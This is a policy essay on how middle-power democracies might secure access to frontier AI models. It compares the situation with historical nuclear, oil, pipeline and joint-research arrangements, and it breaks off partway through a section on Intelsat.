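# How Democracies Without Frontier AI Laboratories Can Secure Access to Frontier AI

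## What access to frontier AI means and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Most other countries depend on models built abroad. This dependence becomes a greater concern once banks, hospitals and armies rely on a model that a foreign company or its government can withdraw. Democracies such as Japan, Germany, Canada and Australia have therefore begun seeking ways to secure the use of frontier models, or a say over them. Writers on the subject call these countries middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China. Here, the term refers to democracies that don't control a frontier laboratory.

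Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips for months to set its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished system. They then run the model to answer requests, which is called inference. Both steps need compute, meaning the chips and the data centres that hold them. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, likens training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing costs the same however many people read the book, while the cost of printing grows with the number of readers. A country that cannot afford to train a frontier model may still be able to afford to run one, if it is allowed to.

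### From the chip to the user abroad

Suppose an insurer in Munich sends a question to Claude, Anthropic's model. The question goes to a data centre, perhaps in Ireland or Virginia, where chips holding a copy of the model's weights compute an answer and send it back. Several parties can interrupt this process, some much faster than others.

Restricting the supply of chips is the slowest way to cut off a country's access to frontier AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That makes chip fabrication a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can hold up everyone after it. The US government also has some control over this supply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts that US rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology,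 and that in 2025 the government imposed a licence requirement on sales of one Nvidia chip to China before reversing the decision. But refusing an export licence, the government permission a seller needs to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad, stops only future shipments. Chips already in place keep working, so a country refused new ones falls behind over a year or two rather than losing access immediately.

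The companies that own data centres can also limit access. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so the insurer may depend on a cloud company it has no contract with. If that company runs short of capacity, it can shift machines to a training run or to customers at home. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, compares this to oil exporters restricting supply, except that nobody can stockpile AI. The host government can also stop a data centre by withholding power or permits, though this would mostly hurt its own users.

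The developer holds a model's weights and decides where copies go. It cannot easily retrieve a copy once someone else has it, so it controls access by keeping the weights to itself and by withholding the next version.

At the last step, the provider can cut off access almost at once by closing an account or blocking a region. Anthropic's consumer terms allow use only in line with its list of supported countries and regions. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* tightened the rule by excluding firms more than 50% owned by companies from places such as China, wherever those firms operate. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes another clause that lets Anthropic suspend a business customer if the law prohibits Anthropic from supplying the service. A standard contract therefore does not protect customers from restrictions imposed by the supplier's government.

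The US government can restrict access quickly and for everyone at once. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until Washington lifted the controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by July access had become an issue at NATO, where Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable in cyber operations.

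Leicht sorts these dangers by severity, which is useful because they need different remedies. A buyer needs to be able to switch suppliers to protect itself against rising prices. It needs providers in several places, or enough compute at home, to protect itself against throttled supply. To prepare for a complete cut-off, it needs something that would keep running regardless, such as a secure national facility for defence work and a weaker model from a friendly country. Switching from one American supplier to another would not help if an order bound them all.

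### Four kinds of access

Most users abroad get access through a subscription or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. This access costs little to start and gives users whatever model the developer currently sells, but they keep nothing when it ends. Leicht objects that customers can rarely enforce the terms of this access because young companies keep changing their prices and the models they offer.

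A hosted copy of a model runs in a data centre inside the customer's country. Local law governs the building and the data in it, and a government can negotiate for reserved capacity. Location alone does not give the customer control, because the developer or its cloud partner usually still administers the weights, and an American firm must obey American orders wherever its machines are.

Holding a model's weights is a much stronger form of access. Whoever has them and enough compute can adapt the model and run it for as long as the hardware lasts, though any copy will fall behind as newer models are developed. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the American companies at the frontier do not release those of their best models. Licences can also restrict how a downloaded model is used. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and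 colleagues, 2025), a memo issued through Oxford that argues for a joint laboratory, notes that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses.

Early access for government testing lets officials examine a model before or instead of a general release, to learn what it could do to their networks. This gives them knowledge and some warning time, but not a service that an economy could run on. In a related arrangement in 2026, Anthropic extended Mythos, then its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites the episode as proof of how much the rest of the world depends on US government decisions.

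Even excellent access to frontier models gives a country little influence over how developers build them. A tester can report a flaw and ask for a change, but the developer can decline. Abecassis and colleagues trace the problem to training, when the developer chooses which data to favour and which behaviour to reinforce, because every application that others later build on the model inherits those choices. A country that holds the weights can make some corrections afterwards. To have more influence, it needs a share in the developer, a seat in the governance of a joint laboratory, or a market large enough that its regulator can set conditions. The European Union has such a market. Brookings acknowledges that access to it has changed how large American technology companies behave, but dismisses regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". The EU therefore has some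 influence over developers, but its access to their models is insecure.

### Where the compute is

Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world AI compute at about 75% in November 2025, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The first two figures come from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known AI clusters, which can only include what companies disclose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which relies on similar records, estimates that it covers 10–20% of the world's total but describes the split between countries as broadly representative. The blueprint's chart also suggests how small the sample was. It lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. These add up to about 1.4 million, while the Stanford HAI report puts the world total at 17.1 million.

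The newest count, an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to track chips and estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. The American share of newly acquired compute has been rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, on a Taiwanese news site. Epoch's summary gives no figure for Europe. The best available source for one is Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project that advocates building far more compute in Europe. Its starting figure is an assumption, supported by its own list of known and announced data centres.

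| Estimate | What it measures | US | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | Known AI clusters, by location | 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% | none given |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | Data-centre power | none given | about 11% | roughly 5% |

Estimates of the smaller shares are uncertain. Europe 2031 notes that China's share falls from 11% to about 5% when measured by computing performance instead of electric power, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Epoch's customs method gives China about 10% by performance and, in 何's account, 18% by number of chips. Estimates that vary this much with the unit cannot settle whether Europe has 4% or 7%. The United States leads by every method. According to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, China had only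 three of the roughly sixty largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026. A month earlier, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reported that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less computing power than the single Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips.

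These are mostly counts of machines by location, which is a poor guide to who may use them. A Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt counts towards Germany's total, even though Microsoft decides who can use it. A German firm can also rent chips in Texas.

### Which democracies are middle powers

Britain is hard to classify because Google DeepMind, one of the few frontier laboratories, has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google's American parent company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where it does the work, and notes that neither connection alone establishes government control. Britain can tax and regulate DeepMind, and it benefits from having the researchers nearby, but it cannot make the company keep serving British users if the US government forbids it. Chatham House's *Can the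 UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) accordingly treats Britain as a middle power that should help the others cooperate.

France and Canada have the opposite arrangement, with home-grown companies, Mistral and Cohere, whose models trail the frontier. Leicht calls both companies fast followers, meaning they copy what has worked elsewhere and stay some months behind at lower cost. They are also only partly independent, since Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money, according to Brookings. Epoch lists eight notable models from South Korea for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. That is impressive for South Korea's resources, but none of the eight matches the best American or Chinese systems. France, Canada and South Korea all count as middle powers. India meets the political part of the definition but not the economic part.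 The United Arab Emirates is building data centres on a very large scale but is not a democracy.

### Why the best models and not merely good ones

Abecassis and colleagues describe democracies without frontier AI laboratories as facing a choice between dependency and weakness. Adopting foreign systems exposes them to whoever controls those systems, while holding back lets their economies and armed forces fall behind. The argument holds only if second-best AI is much worse than the best.

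Leicht makes the fullest case that access to frontier models matters. He argues that in markets with thin margins, a slightly better system can decide who wins, as microseconds already do in high-frequency trading. Governments will face a flood of machine-written filings, lawsuits and synthetic media, and will need comparable tools to process it. Attackers will have near-frontier models, through theft or open release, so defenders with weaker models will start at a disadvantage. This last argument had the most force in 2026. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that new models were making middle powers anxious about their networks, and defenders want to find vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers do. The economic argument relies on an analogy with high-frequency trading, which is unusually winner-takes-all, and Leicht acknowledges that the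 argument is very uncertain.

One counterargument is that near-frontier models serve most purposes. Abecassis and colleagues concede that these models may prove adequate for many commercial applications. Their memo is inconsistent about the size of the gap. One passage puts some open models three months behind the frontier in certain capabilities, while a table puts released open models more than six months behind. Brookings observes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to use. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) goes further in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, rejecting the premise that frontier models are at the core of all value and that Europe must beg for them.

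Much of this dispute depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy's term for the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives, and on how that gap changes. It also depends on how the AI is used. A few hundred specialists defending power grids and payment systems may need modest but uninterrupted access to the very best model. An insurer answering letters needs a great deal of inference at a low price, and last year's model may be good enough. A government that treats these needs as the same will probably pay too much for routine work or leave the specialists without the access they need.

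### The routes to access

Governments had tried or proposed these routes by the end of 2026:

- A government can seek an export licence, or a general exemption, so that its firms may receive American chips and models.
- It can sign a supply contract with a developer that fixes capacity, price and the conditions for withdrawal.
- In a hosting deal, it provides land, power or permits for a foreign firm's data centre and receives something in return, such as reserved computing time.
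- Through an alliance it can try to join the circle that Washington trusts; the main example is Pax Silica, a US-led grouping for securing AI supply chains, which had 24 signatories in September 2026.
- Several states can buy and run compute together.
- They can also found a joint laboratory, an organisation under their shared ownership that would train its own frontier model.

Abecassis and colleagues compare buying closed models, adopting open ones, backing national companies and forming a multinational partnership. They conclude that only the partnership offers both frontier performance and sovereignty at a bearable cost. However, they advocate for the partnership, and their ratings of it are judgements about a laboratory that does not exist.

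A country can pursue several routes at once, and progress on one changes the terms it can get on the others by changing its outside option, which is what it gets if a negotiation fails. For example, a government with a decent model running on its own chips can turn down a bad contract. Leicht thinks middle powers have almost no chance of reaching the frontier themselves, but for this reason would still keep a company like Mistral alive as a joint fallback for European allies.

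## Nuclear and energy partnerships, 1943 to 1982

The belief that an ally gets better terms once it can manage alone long predates AI. Its supporters usually cite Britain, which lost access to American nuclear secrets in 1946, built its own bombs and regained access in 1958. Democracies have also depended on foreign suppliers for reactor fuel, oil and pipeline equipment, and in each case they faced a shortage or a ban. Those disputes are over, so we can check what helped.

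### Britain and the atomic bomb

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, had set out how to build a uranium bomb, and President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. The British felt they led in the science and showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that the early research was "a dwindling asset". By then the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists join the project.

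Churchill and Roosevelt agreed on terms for atomic cooperation at Quebec in August 1943. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), members of a Combined Policy Committee in Washington shared all information, and scientists in the same field shared their research fully. Sharing information on the design and operation of large plants required case-by-case arrangements approved by the committee. The agreement was therefore weakest on the knowledge Britain would need to build its own programme. Neither country could use the bomb against a third without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to industrial benefits beyond what the US president considered fair.

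A year later, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Brown writes that Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement. According to a note in the US State Department edition of the text, responsible American officials had no authenticated copy after his death, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for one.

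In November 1945 President Truman signed a new memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman answered that the phrase covered basic science but not plant designs, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department paper from the early 1950s. Prime Minister Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on work that benefited Britain. The McMahon Act settled the matter in August 1946 by making it a crime to pass on restricted nuclear data, with death as the maximum penalty.

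Britain still had uranium ore that Washington needed. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore evenly. Britain could not yet use its half, so the ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the US government reopened talks, and four of the five aims Arneson listed concerned uranium. The resulting agreement of January 1948, the Modus Vivendi, gave the United States most of the available ore and ended the Quebec Agreement, including the British veto. In return, Britain received exchanges of information in nine areas, though Arneson conceded that in practice the United States shared less than Britain would have liked.

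Uranium therefore gave Britain bargaining power years before it had a bomb, but Britain could use that power only once. When Britain pressed for complete collaboration in 1949, the United States already had what it wanted from the deal. The Americans still offered to make some of their bombs available if Britain cut back its programme. Britain rejected this because it would have been too dependent on the United States, and proposed a variant. The talks collapsed after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, was arrested in February 1950.

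Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but this won back very little access to American nuclear technology. The United States exploded a thermonuclear device a month later, which put Britain years behind again. President Eisenhower thought the 1946 law unreasonable and got Congress to loosen it in 1954, but a 1956 offer of submarine propulsion technology collapsed in a dispute with Congress.

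The case for the hydrogen bomb is better. Britain began work on one in 1954 and ran a series of tests in the Pacific in 1957. Later research shows that two of the spring tests were thermonuclear devices with disappointing yields, and that the test of 8 November succeeded. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, a 1992 article in the London Review of Books, says that none of that year's tests was a true hydrogen bomb, but that they helped to persuade Washington. It recounts a meeting at which American scientists listened politely to the designs Britain had tested, then became attentive when the British showed them an untested two-stage design. On either account, British competence impressed the Americans well before Britain had a hydrogen bomb in service.

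The order of events still suggests that other causes mattered a good deal. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Macmillan, by then prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower within a week. By 25 October, two weeks before the successful November test, the president had promised to seek a change in the law.

Eisenhower had wanted discretion to work with all the NATO allies, but Congress made access depend more heavily on a country's own weapons program. The amended law, still in *The Public Health and Welfare* title of the US Code, allows the exchange of weapons data only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Only Britain qualified. Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Secretary of State Dulles told Macmillan the amendments were "satisfactory though not quite what we had wanted". The two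 governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendments became law.

A country thus had to build its own weapon to gain access, but doing so was not enough. On a plain reading, Britain had met that condition since 1952, yet it waited almost six years, until a Soviet success frightened Washington and a sympathetic president was in office to act on that fear. France tested a bomb in 1960 and never obtained an agreement as broad as Britain's.

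Britain gained a great deal from the agreement. At meetings in August 1958, the Americans disclosed details of nine weapon designs and the British seven. The agreement has lasted ever since, and in 2024 the two governments extended it indefinitely. But Britain was soon building bombs to American designs, and it later bought American missiles to carry its warheads. The London Review of Books article points out the irony that Britain had wanted its own hydrogen bomb to influence American nuclear policy, but the United States ended up with substantial power over British nuclear policy.

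Congress also addressed the weakness that had caused the Hyde Park promise to fail. Under another section of the US Code, international arrangements made after August 1954 override the Atomic Energy Act where the two conflict. This covers treaties and agreements that Congress has approved, but not a president's private promise.

### Reactor fuel

Natural uranium is 0.7% the isotope that reactors burn, and most reactors need fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%. In the 1960s almost every utility outside the communist world that wanted enrichment had to buy it from three plants owned by the US government. The buyer's country first needed an agreement for cooperation with the United States. Many of these agreements contained consent rights, which meant that even after delivery the country needed American permission to reprocess the fuel (extract plutonium from it after use) or pass it to another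 country. According to a government paper in the Ford Presidential Library, the same constraints would apply to fuel from any privately owned American plant.

In 1977 Japan needed American consent to put US-supplied fuel through its newly finished reprocessing plant at Tokai. The Carter administration objected, then after months of talks allowed limited operation for two years. In 1978 the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required stronger consent rights and told the president to renegotiate old agreements. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, had an older agreement that gave Washington no say over reprocessing within the Community, and it resisted renegotiation. American exports to Euratom paused that spring and resumed once it agreed to talk. The agreement that replaced the old one in the 1990s gave Euratom advance consent to reprocessing. Bargaining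 as a bloc helped, though by then Europe also had its own enrichment plants.

The United States stopped taking orders because the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, had no capacity left to sell. According to a commission statement in the Ford Presidential Library, it could contract to supply about 290,000 megawatts of nuclear power stations. The previous July it had signed for only 107,000, about a quarter of that for foreign customers. By the summer of 1974, an official recalled in a transcript held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, contracts had reached 323,000 megawatts, the most that the plants could supply even after a $1.5 billion upgrade. "We closed the order book," he said. The two limits differ because they rest on different assumptions about the plants and their fuel. Customers with firm contracts kept them, but the congressional auditor GAO reported that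 others had only conditional ones. It listed maintaining American leverage among the policy questions this raised.

The US government hoped private industry would build the next plant. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* describes a consortium led by the engineering company Bechtel that planned to spend nearly $3 billion on one. Japan and others could buy shares but would not get access to the classified technology. The consortium never built the plant.

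Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 and founded Urenco the next year, each owning a third. Urenco enriched uranium with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate heavier from lighter gas. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had worked on the design while a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and rebuilt it from memory after he returned to the West in 1956. A committee of the three governments controls the technology and must agree unanimously before anyone transfers it. Urenco had only a few per cent of the market in its first decade, but it can now supply more than a quarter of the world's enrichment.

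France led Eurodif, a uranium enrichment venture founded in 1973, and brought in Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Eurodif used gaseous diffusion, the older method that France had mastered for its weapons programme. France kept the technology and the controlling stake, and its partners paid for a share of the output. The plant opened in 1979 and soon had roughly a quarter of the enrichment capacity outside the communist countries. It drew up to 2,700 megawatts of electricity, while its centrifuge successor needs about 50.

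Sweden withdrew in 1974 and Iran took over its 10% share, lending $1 billion towards construction in exchange for a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the French and Iranian governments disagreed over payment and delivery, and Iran never received the fuel. Iran had a contract and shares, but the plant and the people who could run it were in France.

By the mid-1980s the American share of the market outside the communist countries had fallen from nearly all to about half. The European industry had begun before the American order book closed. Urenco's treaty came four years before the closure, and Eurodif's founders were also at work by the time it happened. The shortage brought them customers and political support. In July 1974 a British minister told Parliament that European governments had agreed a resolution on providing enrichment capacity within the Community (Hansard, 1974).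 They were able to respond because they had started while American fuel was still plentiful. The shortage did not last. Utilities cancelled many of the planned reactors, and some customers that had rushed to sign American contracts were left paying for fuel they did not need.

### Oil and the problem of the stockpile

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. The targeted embargo largely failed because the international oil companies redirected cargoes, so the targets lost little more than other countries. The overall cut in production caused the harm. Consuming countries had no system for sharing the loss, and European governments were reluctant to help the Dutch openly.

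In November 1974 sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency to fix this. Each had to hold emergency stocks, at first equal to 60 days of net oil imports and from 1980 equal to 90. They also agreed in advance how to share oil in a shortage. If the group loses 7% of its normal supply, every member cuts consumption by 7% and covers the rest of its shortfall from stocks, and countries with more oil than the formula gives them must pass some to those with less. If the loss reaches 12%, the cut in consumption rises to 10%. A separate rule covers a single member that loses more than 7% while the others are still well supplied. The scheme starts unless a large majority votes to stop it, so a few nervous governments cannot easily back out.

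The agency did not activate this system in the next crisis, when the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies in 1979. The group's loss stayed below 7%, yet the price of oil more than doubled by the following year. The rule was based only on the volume of oil lost, so it offered no protection against panic buying. The agency later relied on coordinated releases of stocks, beginning with the Gulf War in 1991.

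Leicht compares AI exporters with OPEC and Russia, but a country cannot stockpile inference as it can oil. It could, however, keep chips in reserve, with a copy of a model's weights to run on them. An oil reserve might cover normal use for 90 days and then run out, whereas reserve chips would supply a limited amount of inference each day for as long as they lasted. If a country normally used 100 units of inference a day and its reserve chips could supply 15, a cut-off would leave it at 15% of normal use, on a model that fell further behind every month. The main preparation would be deciding which uses get the 15%, much as the oil agreement obliged governments to plan their cuts in consumption.

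The two parts of the reserve present different problems. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so it would be better to lend them to universities, on condition that they give up access in an emergency, than to leave them idle. Weights cost almost nothing to store, but a developer would have to agree to deposit them with a third party, and an American developer would also need its government's permission. If that government then ordered the cut-off, it could also forbid the release of the weights. In such a crisis, a country can be sure of having only a model it already holds, which for most countries means a published or allied model less capable than the frontier.

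The sharing rule is easier to apply to AI. Governments could promise to run AI for one another's hospitals and emergency services on their own machines. This would work if one member lost its supplier, but it would do little if all of them depended on the same American companies and one order cut off the whole group. Spare machines are of little use without a model to run.

### The Siberian pipeline

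The oil shocks made Western European governments eager to buy Soviet gas. In 1981 their companies won contracts to equip a pipeline from Siberia with compressors and turbines that contained American parts or relied on American designs. That December, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. Some of these companies had signed their contracts before the original ban.

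European governments called the extension unlawful and ordered companies on their territory to ignore it. Britain used a 1980 law on foreign interference in trade to forbid four firms to comply. France issued a requisition order to make Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, deliver compressors that were ready to ship. Italy insisted that its contracts stood, and West Germany encouraged its firms to carry on. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned subsidiary to fulfil its contract. When the compressors left Le Havre in August, Washington barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, and penalised other European suppliers in the following weeks. Dresser France's American parent had also cut off the subsidiary's access to its technical computer files.

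On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had agreed to review their trade with the Soviet Union. France promptly denied being party to any such agreement. Soviet gas began to flow through the pipeline to Western Europe in 1984.

The Europeans won more completely here than in either nuclear case, and in only five months. They had finished machines on their own soil, and their courts and ministers could order local managers to ship them. A French licensee could also make the turbine rotors that General Electric was no longer allowed to sell. But Washington was also in a weak position. It was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which made its demand for sacrifice hard to defend, and American manufacturers were losing orders. It is unclear how long the Europeans could have held out against a government that cared more about the outcome. Their companies did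 suffer from the loss of American parts while the penalties lasted.

### How AI models differ

| Case | How soon a cut-off bites | Could the ally make its own? | How quickly the product ages | Who owned the supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | At once for new information; staff keep what they know | Yes, six years after the 1946 Act | Over several years | US government |
| Reactor fuel | Years, for new reactors | Yes, six years from Eurodif's founding to its plant | Hardly at all | US government |
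| Oil | Weeks | No | Not at all | Producer states and oil companies |
| Pipeline equipment | Weeks or months; finished machines still work | In part, under licence | Slowly | Private companies |
| Frontier models | Almost at once | No middle power has yet | Within months | Private companies under US law |

Every remedy in the earlier cases took longer to work than an AI cut-off would take to have effect. Even the quick European victory of 1982 took five months, and a hospital that has built its work around a model cannot wait that long. Its protection has to be in place before a cut-off, as the oil stocks were.

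Suppliers of AI are more cautious than suppliers of nuclear fuel because the recipient of a model's weights can copy them at no cost, whereas a customer that uses up its enriched uranium must come back for more. Consent rights over later use would also be harder to enforce for AI, since copied weights can run in any sufficiently large data centre, while reprocessing spent fuel needs a large plant that inspectors can visit. The United States therefore has stronger reasons to keep the weights of the best models at home than it had to withhold reactor fuel, which it sold to dozens of countries.

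The main weakness of the British example is that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Britain's first atomic bomb entered squadron service in 1956 and was comparable to an American model of 1949, but it could still destroy a city, which was all that deterrence required. A seven-year-old AI model would be worthless against a current one in cyber defence. An ally that spent twelve years earning its way back to the frontier, as Britain did between 1946 and 1958, would have to keep improving its own system throughout to have something worth trading.

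Frontier models are privately owned, so an ally seeking one needs both a developer willing to sell and a US government willing to allow the sale. At Quebec, Roosevelt could promise Britain everything it wanted because his government owned it. Disagreement between a company and its government sometimes helps the ally, as when American manufacturers lobbied against the pipeline sanctions that were costing them business. But when governments give a company conflicting orders, it tends to obey whichever can hurt it more. Dresser France obeyed the French government because its factory and finished compressors were in France. A foreign company becomes more exposed to its host government once it has built a plant there, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. Anthropic obeyed the US government in June 2026. Like the other leading American developers, it has its staff, model weights and most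 of its computing power in the United States.

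## Joint research facilities and industrial consortia, 1954 to 2024

A country that cannot match a leading power alone can pool its money with others, as the owners of Urenco did to develop uranium centrifuges. Governments have set up joint research facilities and industrial consortia since the 1950s, with very different rules for funding, voting and withdrawal. Proposals for a joint AI laboratory tend to be named after CERN or Airbus, although CERN shares its research results freely and Airbus is a commercial aircraft manufacturer.

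### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, under a convention they signed in 1953. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had started the formal process with a resolution at UNESCO in 1950. In a personal essay he calls close to propaganda, Seifert argues that Washington wanted CERN to bind West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The motive is plausible, though his sourcing is loose.

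CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires each member to pay in proportion to its national income and lets the council cap any one country's share. Each member has one vote, however much it pays. Budgets need two-thirds of the votes cast, so a large contributor cannot block them alone. A country that joins late must pay towards what the others have already built, which removes most of the reward for waiting. Before the convention could take effect, seven states providing 75% of the money had to ratify it, including Switzerland, the host.

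CERN started its first accelerator in 1957 and a much larger one in 1959. In 1952, physicists at Brookhaven, a rival American laboratory, had told visitors from CERN about a new way to focus a beam. CERN redesigned the larger accelerator around this method and had it running some months before Brookhaven's own. Brookhaven could share the method because nobody was going to sell the discoveries made with these machines.

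CERN's convention bars military work and requires the organization to make its results generally available. In 1993 CERN also put the software of the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, into the public domain. American companies made most of the money that the Web later generated. CERN had done what its founders intended, but a government that funds an AI laboratory to gain an economic advantage would probably be dissatisfied with that result.

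Spain left CERN in 1969, largely over the cost, and returned in 1983. In the meantime its physicists could still read everything CERN published. Russia was never a member, but CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its members are Euratom, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. France covers a fifth of the European share, according to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the agency that handles Europe's part. France alone therefore contributes about as much as the United States.

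ITER's members contribute mostly components rather than cash. They agreed on a value for each package of work, and a member earns that value in credits as it reaches milestones, whatever the work costs. This protects the other members from one member's overruns. It also makes the total cost of the machine hard to state, as *ITER's new project baseline*, a note from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, acknowledges.

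Each ITER member wanted its own companies to learn the work, so the members split even single systems among themselves. Europe built ten of the largest magnets and Japan nine. European and South Korean factories make the nine sectors of the steel vessel that will hold the fusion plasma, and engineers found that the edges of some sectors did not match well enough to weld. National agencies hold the contracts with the manufacturers, so ITER's central management has to fix such problems through bodies it does not control. According to the European Commission (2006), Euratom passed work worth about 10% of the construction cost to Japanese suppliers as part of the deal that placed the reactor in France instead of Japan.

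In 2006 ITER's members expected a first test in 2016. They later moved it to 2025, then replaced it in 2024 with a plan to begin research on a more complete machine in 2034. The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) puts the first operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for full fusion power, in 2039. Management attributed the delay to the pandemic, novel components, quality problems and optimistic planning. Slides by Becoulet also list late deliveries and trouble with the regulator. Nobody has measured how much of the delay came from dividing the work by country, and a single owner building something this new would surely have been late too. Still, one would expect late deliveries and parts that do not fit from seven sets of suppliers.

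The cost of ITER to Europe has grown with the delays. In 2010, EU governments approved about €6.6 billion for construction, in 2008 prices. By the 2019 accounts, the estimate had reached €12 billion in the same prices, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that the EU's auditors now put Europe's total contribution at €25.8 billion. That figure appears to use a different price basis, so the real increase is probably smaller than the difference between the figures.

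ITER's members were still following the 2024 schedule in 2026. In July workers installed the sixth of the nine vessel sectors almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The 2024 plan also moved the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. But the ITER treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), runs for 35 years from 2007, and members can extend it by at most ten. To finish the programme, they would have to amend the treaty, which requires every member's agreement.

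Members must also agree unanimously on the director-general, the total budget and any change in the cost shares. On most other matters, their votes are weighted by contribution. A member other than the host may leave after ten years but still owes its share of construction costs. Governments can still withhold money, however. In December 2007, a year after the United States signed, Congress refused almost all the money requested for ITER for the coming year, and the other members could not make the United States pay.

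The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia has kept its place despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for the EU, which still relies on Russian expertise and technology. Britain took part through Euratom, so it lost its place in the European agency when it left Euratom in 2020. Switzerland dropped out later that year and rejoined in January 2026.

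### Intelsat

Intelsat was the first global network of communications satellites. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out its interim terms of August 1964, which listed nineteen founding countries. Each country's quota determined its share of the estimated $200 million cost, its share of ownership and its votes. Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 American law, held a 61% quota and managed the system.

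On important matters, Comsat needed support from other members with a combined 12.5% or more of the votes. Britain had 8.4%, while France and West Germany had 6.1% each and so together fell just short. The allies could delay Comsat if enough of them acted together, but they could decide nothing without it. Quotas shrank as new countries joined, but the terms limited newcomers to 17% in total, which kept Comsat's share just above half.

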